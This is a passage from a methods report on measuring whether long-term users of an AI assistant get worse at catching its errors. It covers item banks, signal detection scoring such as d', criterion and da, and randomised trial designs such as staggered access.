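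*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one. Their criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest effects tended to come from small studies.

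The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every image whether they were right. Most users of an assistant don't get such immediate feedback, so laboratory figures may exaggerate the effect on them. Caruso and colleagues describe sorting tasks without feedback in which the effect reversed, and people counted more things as targets when real targets became rare.

Rarity can still matter without feedback, though. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times without feedback. Some of the 60 participants analysed saw a T in 10% of displays, and the others in 50%. Those with rare targets missed them more often, and most of the analyses attributed most of the difference to mind wandering. A long test with few errors may therefore measure boredom as well as checking.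 That is realistic if the real job is also boring, but a session should not last longer than people normally spend reviewing outputs.

Most of this evidence comes from looking at images, which is a different task from reading a contract. These figures shouldn't be used to convert a score from a test with many errors into an everyday catch rate. Researchers need to measure detection using a test in which errors are about as common as they are at work.

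Realistic error rates make a test inefficient. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a person has to review 400 to encounter 20 errors. Researchers can solve this by measuring groups instead of individuals. If 300 people each review 40 outputs, including two wrong ones, the group has 600 opportunities to catch an error. Those opportunities should cover many different errors, because more ratings can't fully make up for too few items, as Trattner warns.

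An unprompted test should match the error rate at work. A prompted test, which measures ability, could have errors in perhaps a third of its outputs, which would give each person a more precise score. Because the error rates would differ, researchers couldn't attribute the whole gap between the two tests to the prompt. Giving a small group the prompted test at the lower workplace rate would show how much of the gap comes from the prompt and how much from the error rate.

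Comparing long-term users with newcomers on the same test avoids that problem, but a high error rate could still hide a habituation effect. Suppose long-term users have stopped checking because they rarely see a mistake. After finding three errors in the first six outputs, they will probably start checking again, and may do as well as the newcomers.

Rarity also affects the experts who search for natural errors to put in the bank. Adding more experts doesn't necessarily help. Epping and colleagues found that when 10% of cells were cancerous, majority votes of seven students missed more of them than individual students did, because the typical student was already missing more than half. In general, if each person has a chance *p* of being right and their judgements are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

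*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*),

which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below 50%.

Epping and colleagues found a more promising remedy in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. People saw a mix of unlabelled images and images with known answers, and received feedback on the latter. In every condition, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the known-answer images were cancerous than when 20% were. Experts building an item bank could similarly review some known errors, with feedback, while they search the assistant's outputs for new ones. The result is also a reason not to give participants feedback after each item of the error-detection test, since feedback on a test full of errors could change how they check afterwards.

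### Keeping scores comparable over months

Participants need new items in each round, but new items may be easier or harder than the old ones. Trattner's solution is to divide the bank into matched lists and rotate them between people. With three rounds and three lists, or *forms*, the schedule looks like this:

| | Start | Month 3 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Form A | Form B | Form C |
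| Group 2 | Form B | Form C | Form A |
| Group 3 | Form C | Form A | Form B |

Nobody sees the same form twice, and each form appears once in every round. If form C is unusually hard, it lowers the average score in all three rounds instead of making people seem to get worse at month six.

The forms should have the same mix of error types, subjects and lengths, and similar difficulty in a pilot. The pilot also identifies errors that nearly everyone or nearly no one catches, which are of little use for measuring change. Items based on the same document should go on the same form. Otherwise, a participant who reads about a company's accounts in one round will have an advantage when the accounts come up again. Trattner recommends using software and human reviewers to look for such overlaps, including claims that reword earlier ones.

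Rotation is not enough when researchers add items during the study, because the new ones have no counterpart in earlier rounds. They can link the rounds with some shared items, which they give to different people each time, and *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that estimates people's skill and items' difficulty together. In the simplest model, if *P* is the chance that a person catches an error,

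ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = skill − difficulty.

Suppose users catch 60% of the errors at the start. At month six, a quarter of the errors are shared with the first test and the rest are new. Users catch 70% of the shared errors and 50% of the new ones, or 55% overall, so they seem to have become slightly worse. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that everyone tested in a round is equally skilled and that the errors within each set are equally hard. Setting the difficulty of the shared errors at zero gives:

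- skill at the start = ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41
- skill at month six = ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85
- difficulty of the new errors = 0.85 − ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0.85

The users have become better at catching errors, but their overall score fell because the new errors are harder. A real analysis would estimate each person's skill and each item's difficulty separately. Trattner's proposed model for analysing accuracy has the same basic structure, with a term for each person and one for each claim.

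The calculation depends on the shared errors being as hard to catch as before. If colleagues have discussed them, everyone will seem to have improved. The skill measure also reflects how readily a person objects, so researchers have to analyse responses to the correct outputs too.

A single skill score can mislead if months of use teach people about only one type of error. Users might become very good at noticing invented citations while getting no better at spotting faulty reasoning. Trattner suggests considering models in which the difference between groups can vary from claim to claim. Researchers should also report results for each type of error.

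### When the assistant changes

An assistant can change several times during a six-month study. Newer models tend to make fewer and different errors, so tests built around older models' mistakes can quickly become outdated. Shi and colleagues considered more than 40 existing benchmarks, and a common reason for rejecting one was that models already got nearly everything right.

A *fixed bank* keeps the same stock of outputs throughout the study, though each person sees new ones in each round. Because the errors stay the same, it shows whether people have become better or worse at catching them. But it becomes less representative of their work as the study goes on. Users may do badly on a type of error that the assistant stopped making months ago, and forgetting how to spot it may not have harmed their work.

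A *refreshed bank* replaces old outputs with recent ones, including the current model's natural errors. It measures how well people catch the errors they now face, but their scores could change because either they or the assistant changed.

Suppose long-term users have these catch rates:

| | Start | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bank | 60% | 60% |
| Refreshed bank | 60% | 40% |

A developer that used only the fixed bank would conclude that nothing had changed and would not learn that users now miss more of the current model's errors. If it used only the refreshed bank, it might blame the users for a change in the product. The results from both banks together suggest that people catch the old errors as well as before but that the new ones are harder to catch.

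Newcomers' scores at month six would show whether past use also affects error detection. If newcomers also catch 40% of the current errors, the errors are just harder to catch. If they catch 55%, long-term users are at a disadvantage, perhaps because they still look for the previous model's mistakes or trust the assistant based on its past performance.

The outputs stored in either bank need good records. Trattner recommends archiving the model version, prompts, outputs, retrieved sources and error rates where possible. Without these records, researchers could not later tell whether a new type of error came from a new model or a change in the prompts.

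### Testing with good, mediocre and poor assistance

Joint Activity Testing measures how people perform when the AI does well, moderately or badly. This helps show how strongly its outputs mislead people, which labelling them correct or wrong doesn't. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, researchers in the university's Cognitive Systems Engineering Lab developed the method in 2020, mainly for medical and military uses.

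*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is a first-hand account of an intensive care study. In the study, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI-predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both. Good performance meant rating emergency patients high and other patients low.

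Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages seem to compare how well participants separated emergencies from other cases with and without AI. If so, a 100% drop means they no longer separated them at all, and a larger drop means they were more worried about patients who were not in danger than about those who were. Adding notes to the predictions made no significant difference, while notes alone had similar but weaker effects.

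The AI struggled with some cases that participants found easy on their own, but its misleading predictions led them to misjudge those cases too. An item bank should therefore include errors on tasks that people can do easily without help. If it contains only difficult tasks, researchers can't tell whether participants missed an error because they trusted the assistant or because they didn't know the answer. Researchers could measure how hard each task is by having a separate group do it without the assistant.

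The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. Each participant saw only ten cases, so the results at either extreme may depend on a few unusual patients, and nearly all the participants were students. Participants rated patients instead of flagging errors, so the study measures how much bad advice changed their judgement rather than how many errors they caught. The developers acknowledge that their method is slower and more expensive than testing an AI alone. Still, any item bank would benefit from grading its outputs by how misleading they are. Over several months, this could show whether people still resist obviously bad advice while becoming more vulnerable to plausible mistakes.

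### New kinds of task and outside help

Someone may learn to catch an assistant's errors in leases without getting better at catching them in anything else. Trattner groups new test claims by how closely they resemble the ones people have practised on. For a person who has spent six months reviewing summaries of leases, the equivalent groups might be:

- *Near transfer*: a new lease with a familiar kind of problem, such as a wrong date.
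- *Intermediate transfer*: a lease whose summary can be checked only against a different kind of evidence, such as a housing statute.
- *Far transfer*: an insurance claim that calls for the same strategy of comparing a summary with its source.

Improvement only on near transfer would suggest that the user has learned how this assistant handles leases, while improvement on all three groups would suggest a more general skill at checking. Each group needs several correct and several wrong outputs, or one unusual item could decide the result.

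Researchers also have to decide what resources people may use. Trattner points out that tests with and without sources measure different abilities. A programmer who can't run the code has to find a bug by reading, which she may rarely do at work. The best default is to keep the rules the same in every round and allow whatever people normally use, because checking usually means looking something up or trying it out.

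The test needs a separate rule for whether participants may use other AI systems. If participants can paste an output into a second chatbot, the test partly measures how well that chatbot finds errors. If they normally do that at work, an unprompted test should allow and record it. A test of what people can catch by themselves should forbid it, but researchers can't fully enforce the ban when participants take the test at home. Trattner recommends reporting the checks for forbidden help and their limits.

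### Correcting planted falsehoods

A participant who misses a planted error may leave the study believing something false, so researchers need to explain every planted error afterwards and give the correct information with a reliable source. They need to do the same for the natural errors in the bank, since participants may have believed those too.

In a study with several rounds, it is hard to decide when to correct participants' mistakes, because corrections also train them. People who learn at month three that they missed four invented citations will probably look for invented citations at month six. But researchers should not leave people with harmful beliefs for months to protect the data. Trattner argues that necessary corrections should not wait, and that researchers should treat them as part of what participants experienced, standardising them where possible.

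Researchers should correct a false drug dose as soon as the participant has answered. They can correct less dangerous errors at the end of the session, which avoids giving feedback on each item during the test. Every participant should get the corrections in the same form, whether or not they caught the errors, so that differences in what researchers told them don't cause differences in later scores.

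Even then, long-term users who have taken earlier tests will have had more corrections than newcomers taking their first. Researchers can measure this effect by randomly choosing some long-term users to take no tests until month six. If those users catch fewer errors than the ones who took every test, people have learned to check from the tests and corrections.

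## Scoring the test

Months of use can change both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, so researchers have to interpret the two together. Suppose users take a prompted test with 20 wrong and 20 correct outputs. At the start, they catch an average of 12 errors and flag four correct outputs. After six months, they catch only eight errors. Whether they have become worse at recognising errors depends on their false alarms, which could have gone either way:

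| | Month 0 | Month 6, fewer false alarms | Month 6, more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Outputs judged correctly | 70% | 65% | 55% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.09 | 1.03 | 0.27 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.39 |

Sensitivity and criterion come from *signal detection theory*, which psychologists first used to study perception, such as how well people hear a faint tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses, including lie detection, medical diagnosis and factory inspection. In a test of error-catching, the signal is a wrong output.

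### Suspicion and the threshold for objecting

Signal detection theory assumes that each output makes the reader more or less suspicious, and that the reader objects when suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs raise more suspicion on average, but a subtle error may look fine and a surprising true statistic may look wrong, so a graph of suspicion would show two overlapping bell curves, one for correct outputs and one for wrong ones. Sensitivity is the distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations (a standard measure of a curve's spread).

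Researchers can't observe suspicion, but they can work out where the threshold lies from the share of each curve above it. The function *z* does the conversion. For any share *p*, z(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. In Excel, the function is NORMSINV. The two formulas are:

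d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

At month 0, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(20%) is −0.84, so d′ is 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09 and c is (0.84 − 0.25)/2, or about 0.29. A d′ of 0 would mean that people flag wrong and correct outputs equally often. The criterion, c, is the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the two peaks. A person whose threshold is at the midpoint leans neither way, and a positive c means the person leans towards accepting.

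With the peak for correct outputs set at 0, the peak for wrong outputs is at 1.09 at month 0 and the threshold is at 0.84. If false alarms later fall to 10%, the peak for wrong outputs barely moves, to 1.03, but the threshold rises to 1.28, so users need more evidence before they object. If false alarms instead rise to 30%, the peak for wrong outputs drops to 0.27, which means users now have trouble telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

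### What each pattern calls for

The more accepting users could catch 60% of errors again by lowering their threshold for objecting, which would return their false alarm rate to about 22%. They need a reason to object more readily rather than more training. Their employer could make objections quicker to file, or stop judging people only on how fast they approve work.

The users who have lost sensitivity would have to flag 49% of correct outputs to catch 60% of the wrong ones, so urging them to be vigilant would mostly produce false alarms. They need practice at the work, lessons on how the assistant fails, or better tools for checking its outputs.

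Both patterns occur in other fields. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that this is usually because their threshold changes, not their sensitivity. Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening*, describe the opposite change among airport screeners the day after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Many began rejecting bags at the slightest doubt, which raised both hits and false alarms but left their ability about the same.

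Training can raise sensitivity rather than just make people more suspicious. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that a session on spotting AI-generated images raised analysts' d′ by 0.36, while their criterion shifted by only 0.12, a change that could be due to chance. The trainers included real photographs with flaws such as compression marks to teach analysts that a flaw alone doesn't prove an image is AI-generated. Lessons on an assistant's errors could similarly include correct outputs that look odd.

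A more accepting user isn't necessarily a worse one. Suppose the rates in the table held at work, where 50 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong. Between month 0 and month 6, the more accepting users would miss ten more errors but raise 95 fewer false alarms. That change is for the worse if a missed error does more harm than about nine and a half false alarms, which is clearly true for a drug dose but may not be for a typing mistake.

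Sensitivity can also fall without any loss of skill. If people with the month 0 rates accept half the outputs without looking at them, their catch rate falls to 30%, their false alarm rate to 10% and their d′ to 0.76, even though they judge the other half as well as before. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists poor interfaces, too little time and lack of motivation among the reasons people fail to notice signs of trouble. A fall in d′ on an unprompted test is therefore weak evidence of lost ability unless d′ also falls on the prompted test.

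### Counting only located errors

Someone who flags 30% of outputs at random will flag about 30% of the wrong ones without noticing any errors. Participants should therefore have to mark the faulty passage and say what is wrong with it, and a catch should count only if they get both right.

Two graders should score the explanations without knowing who wrote them or in which month. When a participant points out a real error that the experts overlooked, the researchers should correct the item bank instead of recording a false alarm.

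This stricter rule distorts d′ because it lowers the catch rate but not the false alarm rate. If the random flagger marks the right passage one time in ten, the catch rate is 3% and the false alarm rate is 30%. The resulting d′ of −1.36 could be misread as a sign that this person can recognise errors but approves them on purpose.

Researchers can solve this problem with the matched versions in the item bank, by counting how often people mark the passage with the planted error in the faulty version and how often they mark the same passage in the correct version. The random flagger marks it 3% of the time in both, which gives a d′ of 0. For an omission, researchers can count how often people name the same thing as missing in each version. They can't include explanations in this calculation, because nobody can correctly explain an error that isn't there. They should use the share of errors that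 people both located and explained as the main catch rate, and calculate d′ and c from the marks.

### Rates of 0% and 100%

Few people will mark any one passage in a correct output, so many participants will have no false alarms under this rule. Their d′ would be infinite, because a bell curve never quite reaches zero. The standard remedy is the *log-linear correction*:

corrected rate = (number flagged + 0.5) / (number shown + 1)

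Someone who catches 12 of 20 errors and raises no false alarms in 20 correct outputs has a corrected hit rate of 12.5/21 (59.5%) and a corrected false-alarm rate of 0.5/21 (2.4%). That gives a d′ of 2.22. Another common rule changes only rates of 0% and 100%, so that 0 out of 20 becomes 0.5 out of 20.

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the two rules in simulations where he knew the true d′. The log-linear correction was usually closer to the true value and always underestimated it, while the other rule could overestimate or underestimate it. Supporters of the log-linear correction apply it to everyone, whether or not they have an extreme rate, but *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, applied it only to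 rates of 0 or 1. Correcting everyone is safer when comparing long-term users with newcomers, since one group may have many more extreme rates than the other.

Neither rule removes the problem. In one of Hautus's simulations, people with a true d′ of 1 who objected to nearly everything scored an average of 0.56 after 100 trials under the rule that changes only extreme rates. The theory is symmetrical, so people who object to almost nothing would get similarly low scores. Long-term users who have come to accept almost everything could therefore look less skilled than they are.

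### When some errors are much more obvious than others

The formula for d′ assumes that suspicion varies as much among wrong outputs as among correct ones. That assumption is doubtful if some errors are glaring and others nearly invisible. In *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026) analysed 11 datasets in which people looked for faint patterns or letters. On average, the spread was 1.4 to 1.5 times as large when a target was present as when it was absent.

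Unequal spread makes d′ depend on the threshold. In an example Miyoshi and colleagues calculated, people with a true sensitivity of 1.18 got a d′ of 1.33 with a strict threshold and 0.67 with a lenient one. A strict threshold for reporting errors is what accepting users have, so d′ could flatter them and hide a real loss. The recommended alternative is dₐ, which allows for the difference in spread:

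dₐ = [σ × z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)] / √((1 + σ²) / 2)

Here σ is the spread for wrong outputs divided by the spread for correct ones. When σ is 1, dₐ equals d′. If it were 1.5 in the worked example, the scores would be:

| | Month 0 | Month 6, fewer false alarms | Month 6, more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1.09 | 1.03 | 0.27 |
| dₐ, if σ is 1.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| A′ | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

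The users who seemed almost as good as before would have lost about a quarter of their sensitivity. The conclusion that only their threshold changed depends on an assumption that researchers can't test with two rates alone.

Researchers can estimate σ by having people rate each output on a scale from "surely correct" to "surely wrong". They first count only "surely wrong" as an objection, then add "probably wrong", and so on. Each step gives a new catch rate and false alarm rate. If they plot z(catch rate) against z(false alarm rate), the points should fall along a line with a slope of 1/σ. Miyoshi and colleagues got similar results from response times, because people tend to answer faster when they are sure. Response times are less likely to work for contracts, because the time taken depends heavily on a contract's length.

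The last row of the table shows a popular measure that needs no bell curves. With *H* for the catch rate and *F* for the false alarm rate, and *H* at least as large as *F*,

A′ = 0.5 + (*H* − *F*)(1 + *H* − *F*) / (4*H*(1 − *F*)).

An A′ of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend reporting A′ alongside d′, because the answers of 62 people searching X-ray images for bombs didn't fit the bell-curve model that d′ is based on. They also acknowledge that A′ depends partly on how readily people object.

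Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) are much more critical of d′ in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*. They simulated thousands of memory experiments comparing groups with the same sensitivity but different thresholds. A sound measure should show a false difference in about 5% of them. d′, A′ and the catch rate minus the false alarm rate produced false differences far too often, while dₐ stayed close to 5% in almost all conditions. A larger study wouldn't help, because the error comes from the measure and not from chance. Since months of use may well change people's thresholds, dₐ is the better main score wherever researchers can collect confidence ratings. They can also report d′ for comparison with other studies.

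### Analysing people and items together

Testing one person on 40 outputs gives only a rough score. A d′ of 1.09 from 20 wrong and 20 correct outputs has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.9. An unprompted test with two errors per person gives no usable individual score.

Adding everyone's answers together before calculating d′ can also make people seem less sensitive than they are. Suppose two people each have a d′ of 2, but one leans towards objecting (c = −0.5) and the other towards accepting (c = 0.5). Their combined rates give a d′ of only 1.77. If months of use made some people more trusting and others more sceptical, the group would seem to have lost sensitivity even if nobody had.

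*Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues for *multilevel models*, which analyse every answer at once while allowing people to differ. A simple one for this test would be

z(chance of objecting) = −c + d′ × *w* + *item*,

where *w* is ½ for a wrong output and −½ for a correct one. The *item* term allows for some outputs drawing more objections than others, so that a few peculiar ones don't decide the result. Each person has their own c and d′, and the estimates for people with few answers stay close to their group's average. Comparing the averages for long-term users and newcomers gives one habituation effect on readiness to object and another on sensitivity. With confidence ratings, researchers can extend the model to allow for unequal spread.

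### Equal accuracy with different thresholds

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Two studies from 2026 build on this work.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a particular theme. GPT-4's answers, which they had prepared in advance, were right 70% of the time. Some people got a recommendation, with or without an explanation or tools for exploring other interpretations. Others could explore the evidence without a recommendation, and a control group had no AI.

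Accuracy and sensitivity didn't differ significantly between the designs, but the criterion did. People who got recommendations had a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the control group's, meaning they needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation didn't differ significantly from the control group. The criterion also fell between the first ten questions and the last ten with two of the recommendation designs, so it can change within about half an hour.

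Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, but the label may be too strong. The baseline criterion in their model was 1.16, so people were very reluctant to report a theme, and the recommendations seem to have moved them closer to neutral. Participants were also detecting themes, not AI errors, so a lower criterion doesn't mean that they accepted more wrong advice. Benk and Miller also say that experts are as susceptible as novices, because knowledge of the task predicted sensitivity but not the criterion. But their participants were lay people, and the "experts" were those who knew more about such puzzles.

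*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake headlines. When their own answer conflicted with the AI's, people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. These averages imply a d′ of only about 0.43, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad. They also mostly kept their own answers, perhaps because in six of the datasets they had already judged the same cases without the AI.

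Berger and colleagues treat correct advice as the signal, so in their paper a positive criterion means a tendency to reject advice. If wrong advice is the signal instead, the same behaviour gives a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 66%. d′ stays at 0.43, but the criterion, c, changes from 0.63 to −0.63. Anyone comparing criteria across studies has to check which convention each study uses.

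The researchers propose having a person and the AI answer independently, with a second person deciding when they disagree. Across the datasets, this method was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice, but 11.9 points less accurate on cases the AI got wrong. Again, overall accuracy rose while fewer of the AI's errors were corrected.

### Confidence, checking, time and self-ratings

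Confidence ratings can also show whether people know which outputs to doubt. If a person states the probability that an output is wrong, researchers can score it with the *Brier score*:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is correct. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 80% sure that an output is wrong scores 0.04 if it is wrong and 0.64 if it is correct.

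When errors are rare, people can get a good average Brier score without checking any outputs. If 5% of outputs are wrong, someone who answers "5%" every time averages 0.0475 overall but 0.90 on the wrong outputs, where 0 is a perfect score and 1 is the worst. Researchers should therefore report the score separately for wrong and correct outputs. Asking people how likely an output is to be wrong also prompts them to look for errors, so these ratings belong in the prompted test.

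A scale without a midpoint avoids the question of how to score "not sure" answers. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* left these answers out of its sensitivity scores. In a study lasting several months, leaving them out could hide a change if users became unsure more often.

Records of the checks people make during the test, such as searching for a cited judgment or running a patch, can help explain a change in the catch rate. Suppose users catch 70% of errors when they make a relevant check and 20% when they don't. If they check 80% of the wrong outputs at month 0 and 40% at month 6, their catch rate falls from 60% to 40%, although their checks work as well as before. This breakdown is only suggestive, because people choose what to check and may choose the errors that are easiest to confirm. An expert may also catch an error by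 reading, which leaves no record. A recorded check may also be a poor one. Recchia and colleagues found that their participants' own research made them more confident in wrong answers.

Time is even harder to interpret. Benk and Miller's participants took 48.5 seconds per decision when they explored the evidence without a recommendation and 28.9 seconds when they got only a recommendation, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. Very short times are more informative, since nobody can check a two-page memo in four seconds. Researchers should also record time because a user who keeps the same catch rate but takes half as long has become more efficient.

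Self-rated skill can't replace any of these scores, because people don't know about the errors they missed. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered statements made up by a language model, 18% said they hadn't, and 14% weren't sure. One participant said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

Self-ratings are useful when researchers can compare them with a test score. At the end of a prompted test, researchers can ask people to estimate how many errors they missed, before showing them any corrections. A user who misses 12 of 20 errors but estimates two sees little reason to check more carefully. Someone who misses the same number and estimates 12 may already know which work to give to someone else.

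## Running the study over months

A study of habituation compares long-term users of an assistant with first-time users, who are getting harder to find. OpenAI alone has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Most people still don't use AI. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used it in the first quarter of 2026, with rates of 31.3% in the United States and 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates. But late adopters tend to differ from early ones, as Hicke and Tomlinson found among Bing Copilot users, so researchers need to randomly assign who uses the assistant and when.

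### Finding a comparison group

The obvious approach, asking a random half of regular users to stop using AI, would probably be hard to carry out. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had trouble with even a milder version. It asked experienced open-source programmers to list the tasks they planned to do, then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. In the first round, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a new round that August, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, but more people declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed.

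METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. It now estimated that AI saved programmers from the first study 18% of their time and new recruits 4%, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were those with the most to gain from AI. A study of error-catching could lose the same kinds of people. If those who refuse to work without AI are also the ones whose habits it has changed most, long-term use will look less harmful than it is.

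Researchers could avoid taking AI away from anyone by recruiting people who don't yet use it and giving it to a random half. This gives a clean comparison, but the pool of non-users is small. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 63% of 2,500 workers surveyed on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants, used ChatGPT at least weekly. People who start using AI this late may also respond to it differently from those who started early.

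Staggered access in a workplace is more promising, because everyone gets the assistant eventually and the late starters serve as newcomers. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 firms for up to six months after a random half received Microsoft's Copilot. Each firm could buy at most 300 licences, so most employees would have gone without anyway, and a lottery was a fair way to allocate some of them. A firm introducing a new assistant, or an expensive new feature, could do the same today.

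It is hard to make the late starters wait. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of a coding assistant among 1,746 Microsoft programmers. Only 8.5% of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders five months later raised the figure to 42.5%, but within about two months the comparison group was asking for access too, and Microsoft ended the trial. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, which gave an assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 newer customer-service agents and made the rest wait just four weeks before launching it for everyone.

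If researchers can't make anyone wait for the assistant, they can encourage a randomly chosen half of the participants to use it, but encouragement often has little effect. In January 2024, eight months after the Microsoft trial ended, 75.6% of the programmers who had received the emails had tried the assistant, compared with 64.0% of the others. With a gap of 11.6 points, a 10-point fall in the catch rate among users would put the encouraged group's average only 1.2 points below the other group's. Detecting that difference would take about 74 times as many people (1/0.116²) as a trial in which everyone followed their assignment.

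Stronger encouragement may increase adoption. In a trial at Accenture, a consulting firm, the group that got access first also got training and encouragement from managers. Four months after everyone had access, 69.4% of that group had adopted the assistant, compared with 24.4% of the others. But training can change how people check an assistant's work, so a difference in catch rates might come from the training instead of months of use.

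Researchers can randomly assign users to different versions of an interface without withholding the assistant from anyone. Half the users might see the assistant's answers as usual while the other half see the evidence before the answer, and everyone would take the same test after six months. This shows which version leaves people better at catching errors, which is often what a developer most needs to know. It can't show whether using the assistant at all has changed that ability, because both versions might have made people worse.

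Researchers can also pay people to give up AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to abstain from AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, paid at a rate of $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for conversations on other devices. Of the people in the 14-day group who finished, 81% complied fully. The researchers had screened 7,900 people to find 1,250 who were eligible and willing to accept the payment.

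A two-week break from AI shows how people recover from using it, which may not match the effect of months of use. A skill that faded over a year might take more than two weeks to return. A longer break would be expensive, at $1,040 per person for six months, and METR's experience suggests that the heaviest users would refuse.

The notice for the University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* describes a variant in which the same people go through four phases in about two weeks: normal access, a block they can bypass, a full block, and normal access again. Comparing people with themselves requires fewer participants, but if everyone goes through the phases in that order, practice at the lab tasks could hide a loss of ability.

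Staggered access is the best of these options for an employer or developer introducing something new. If everyone already has the assistant, randomly assigning people to different versions of the interface is the most realistic option.

### Staggered starts and stops

The *stepped double wedge design*, which Wang and Baiocchi propose, is a fuller form of staggered access. An ordinary stepped wedge trial staggers only the dates on which people start. The double version also staggers the dates on which others stop, so that researchers can estimate all four effects of assistance. With tests at the start, month 3 and month 6, it needs six groups:

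| Group | Months 0–3 | Months 3–6 | From month 6 | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | On | On | On | 19% |
| Never | Off | Off | Off | 22% |
| Start at month 3 | Off | On | On | 16% |
| Start at month 6 | Off | Off | On | 18% |
| Stop at month 3 | On | Off | Off | 11% |
| Stop at month 6 | On | On | Off | 13% |

The shares come from Wang and Baiocchi's formula, which chooses group sizes to keep the combined error in the four effects as small as possible in the worst case. The steps are:

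1. Assign people to the six groups at random before anyone has the assistant.
2. Switch the assistant on or off for each group on its assigned date.
3. Test people immediately after each switch. Someone who started at month 3 is a newcomer on the first day but not by month 5.
4. Compare groups that differ only in their past or present access.

At month 6, the comparisons are:

| Effect | Group | Minus |
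|---|---|---|
| Global | Always | Never |
| Immediate | Start at month 6 | Never |
| Habituation | Always | Start at month 6 |
| Skilling | Stop at month 6 | Never |

At month 3, researchers can combine the group due to stop using the assistant at month 6 with the group that always has it, since both have had the same access so far. They can also combine the group due to start at month 6 with the group that never gets the assistant, since neither has had any access yet.

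A study that measures only catch rates can be simpler, because habituation is the only one of the four effects measured by comparing two catch rates. Measuring it requires the "always" group and a new group of starters for each test, since taking a test exposes starters to the assistant's outputs. The "never" and "stop" groups become useful when researchers also test people without the assistant.

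The design assumes that participants don't affect one another, which is doubtful in an office where people swap stories about the assistant's blunders. Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole sites or clusters of people together in such cases. Microsoft did this for 1,130 of its programmers, in teams averaging 6.2 people. Team members tend to resemble one another, so each adds less information. The required number of people grows by a factor of roughly

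1 + (team size − 1) × correlation within teams.

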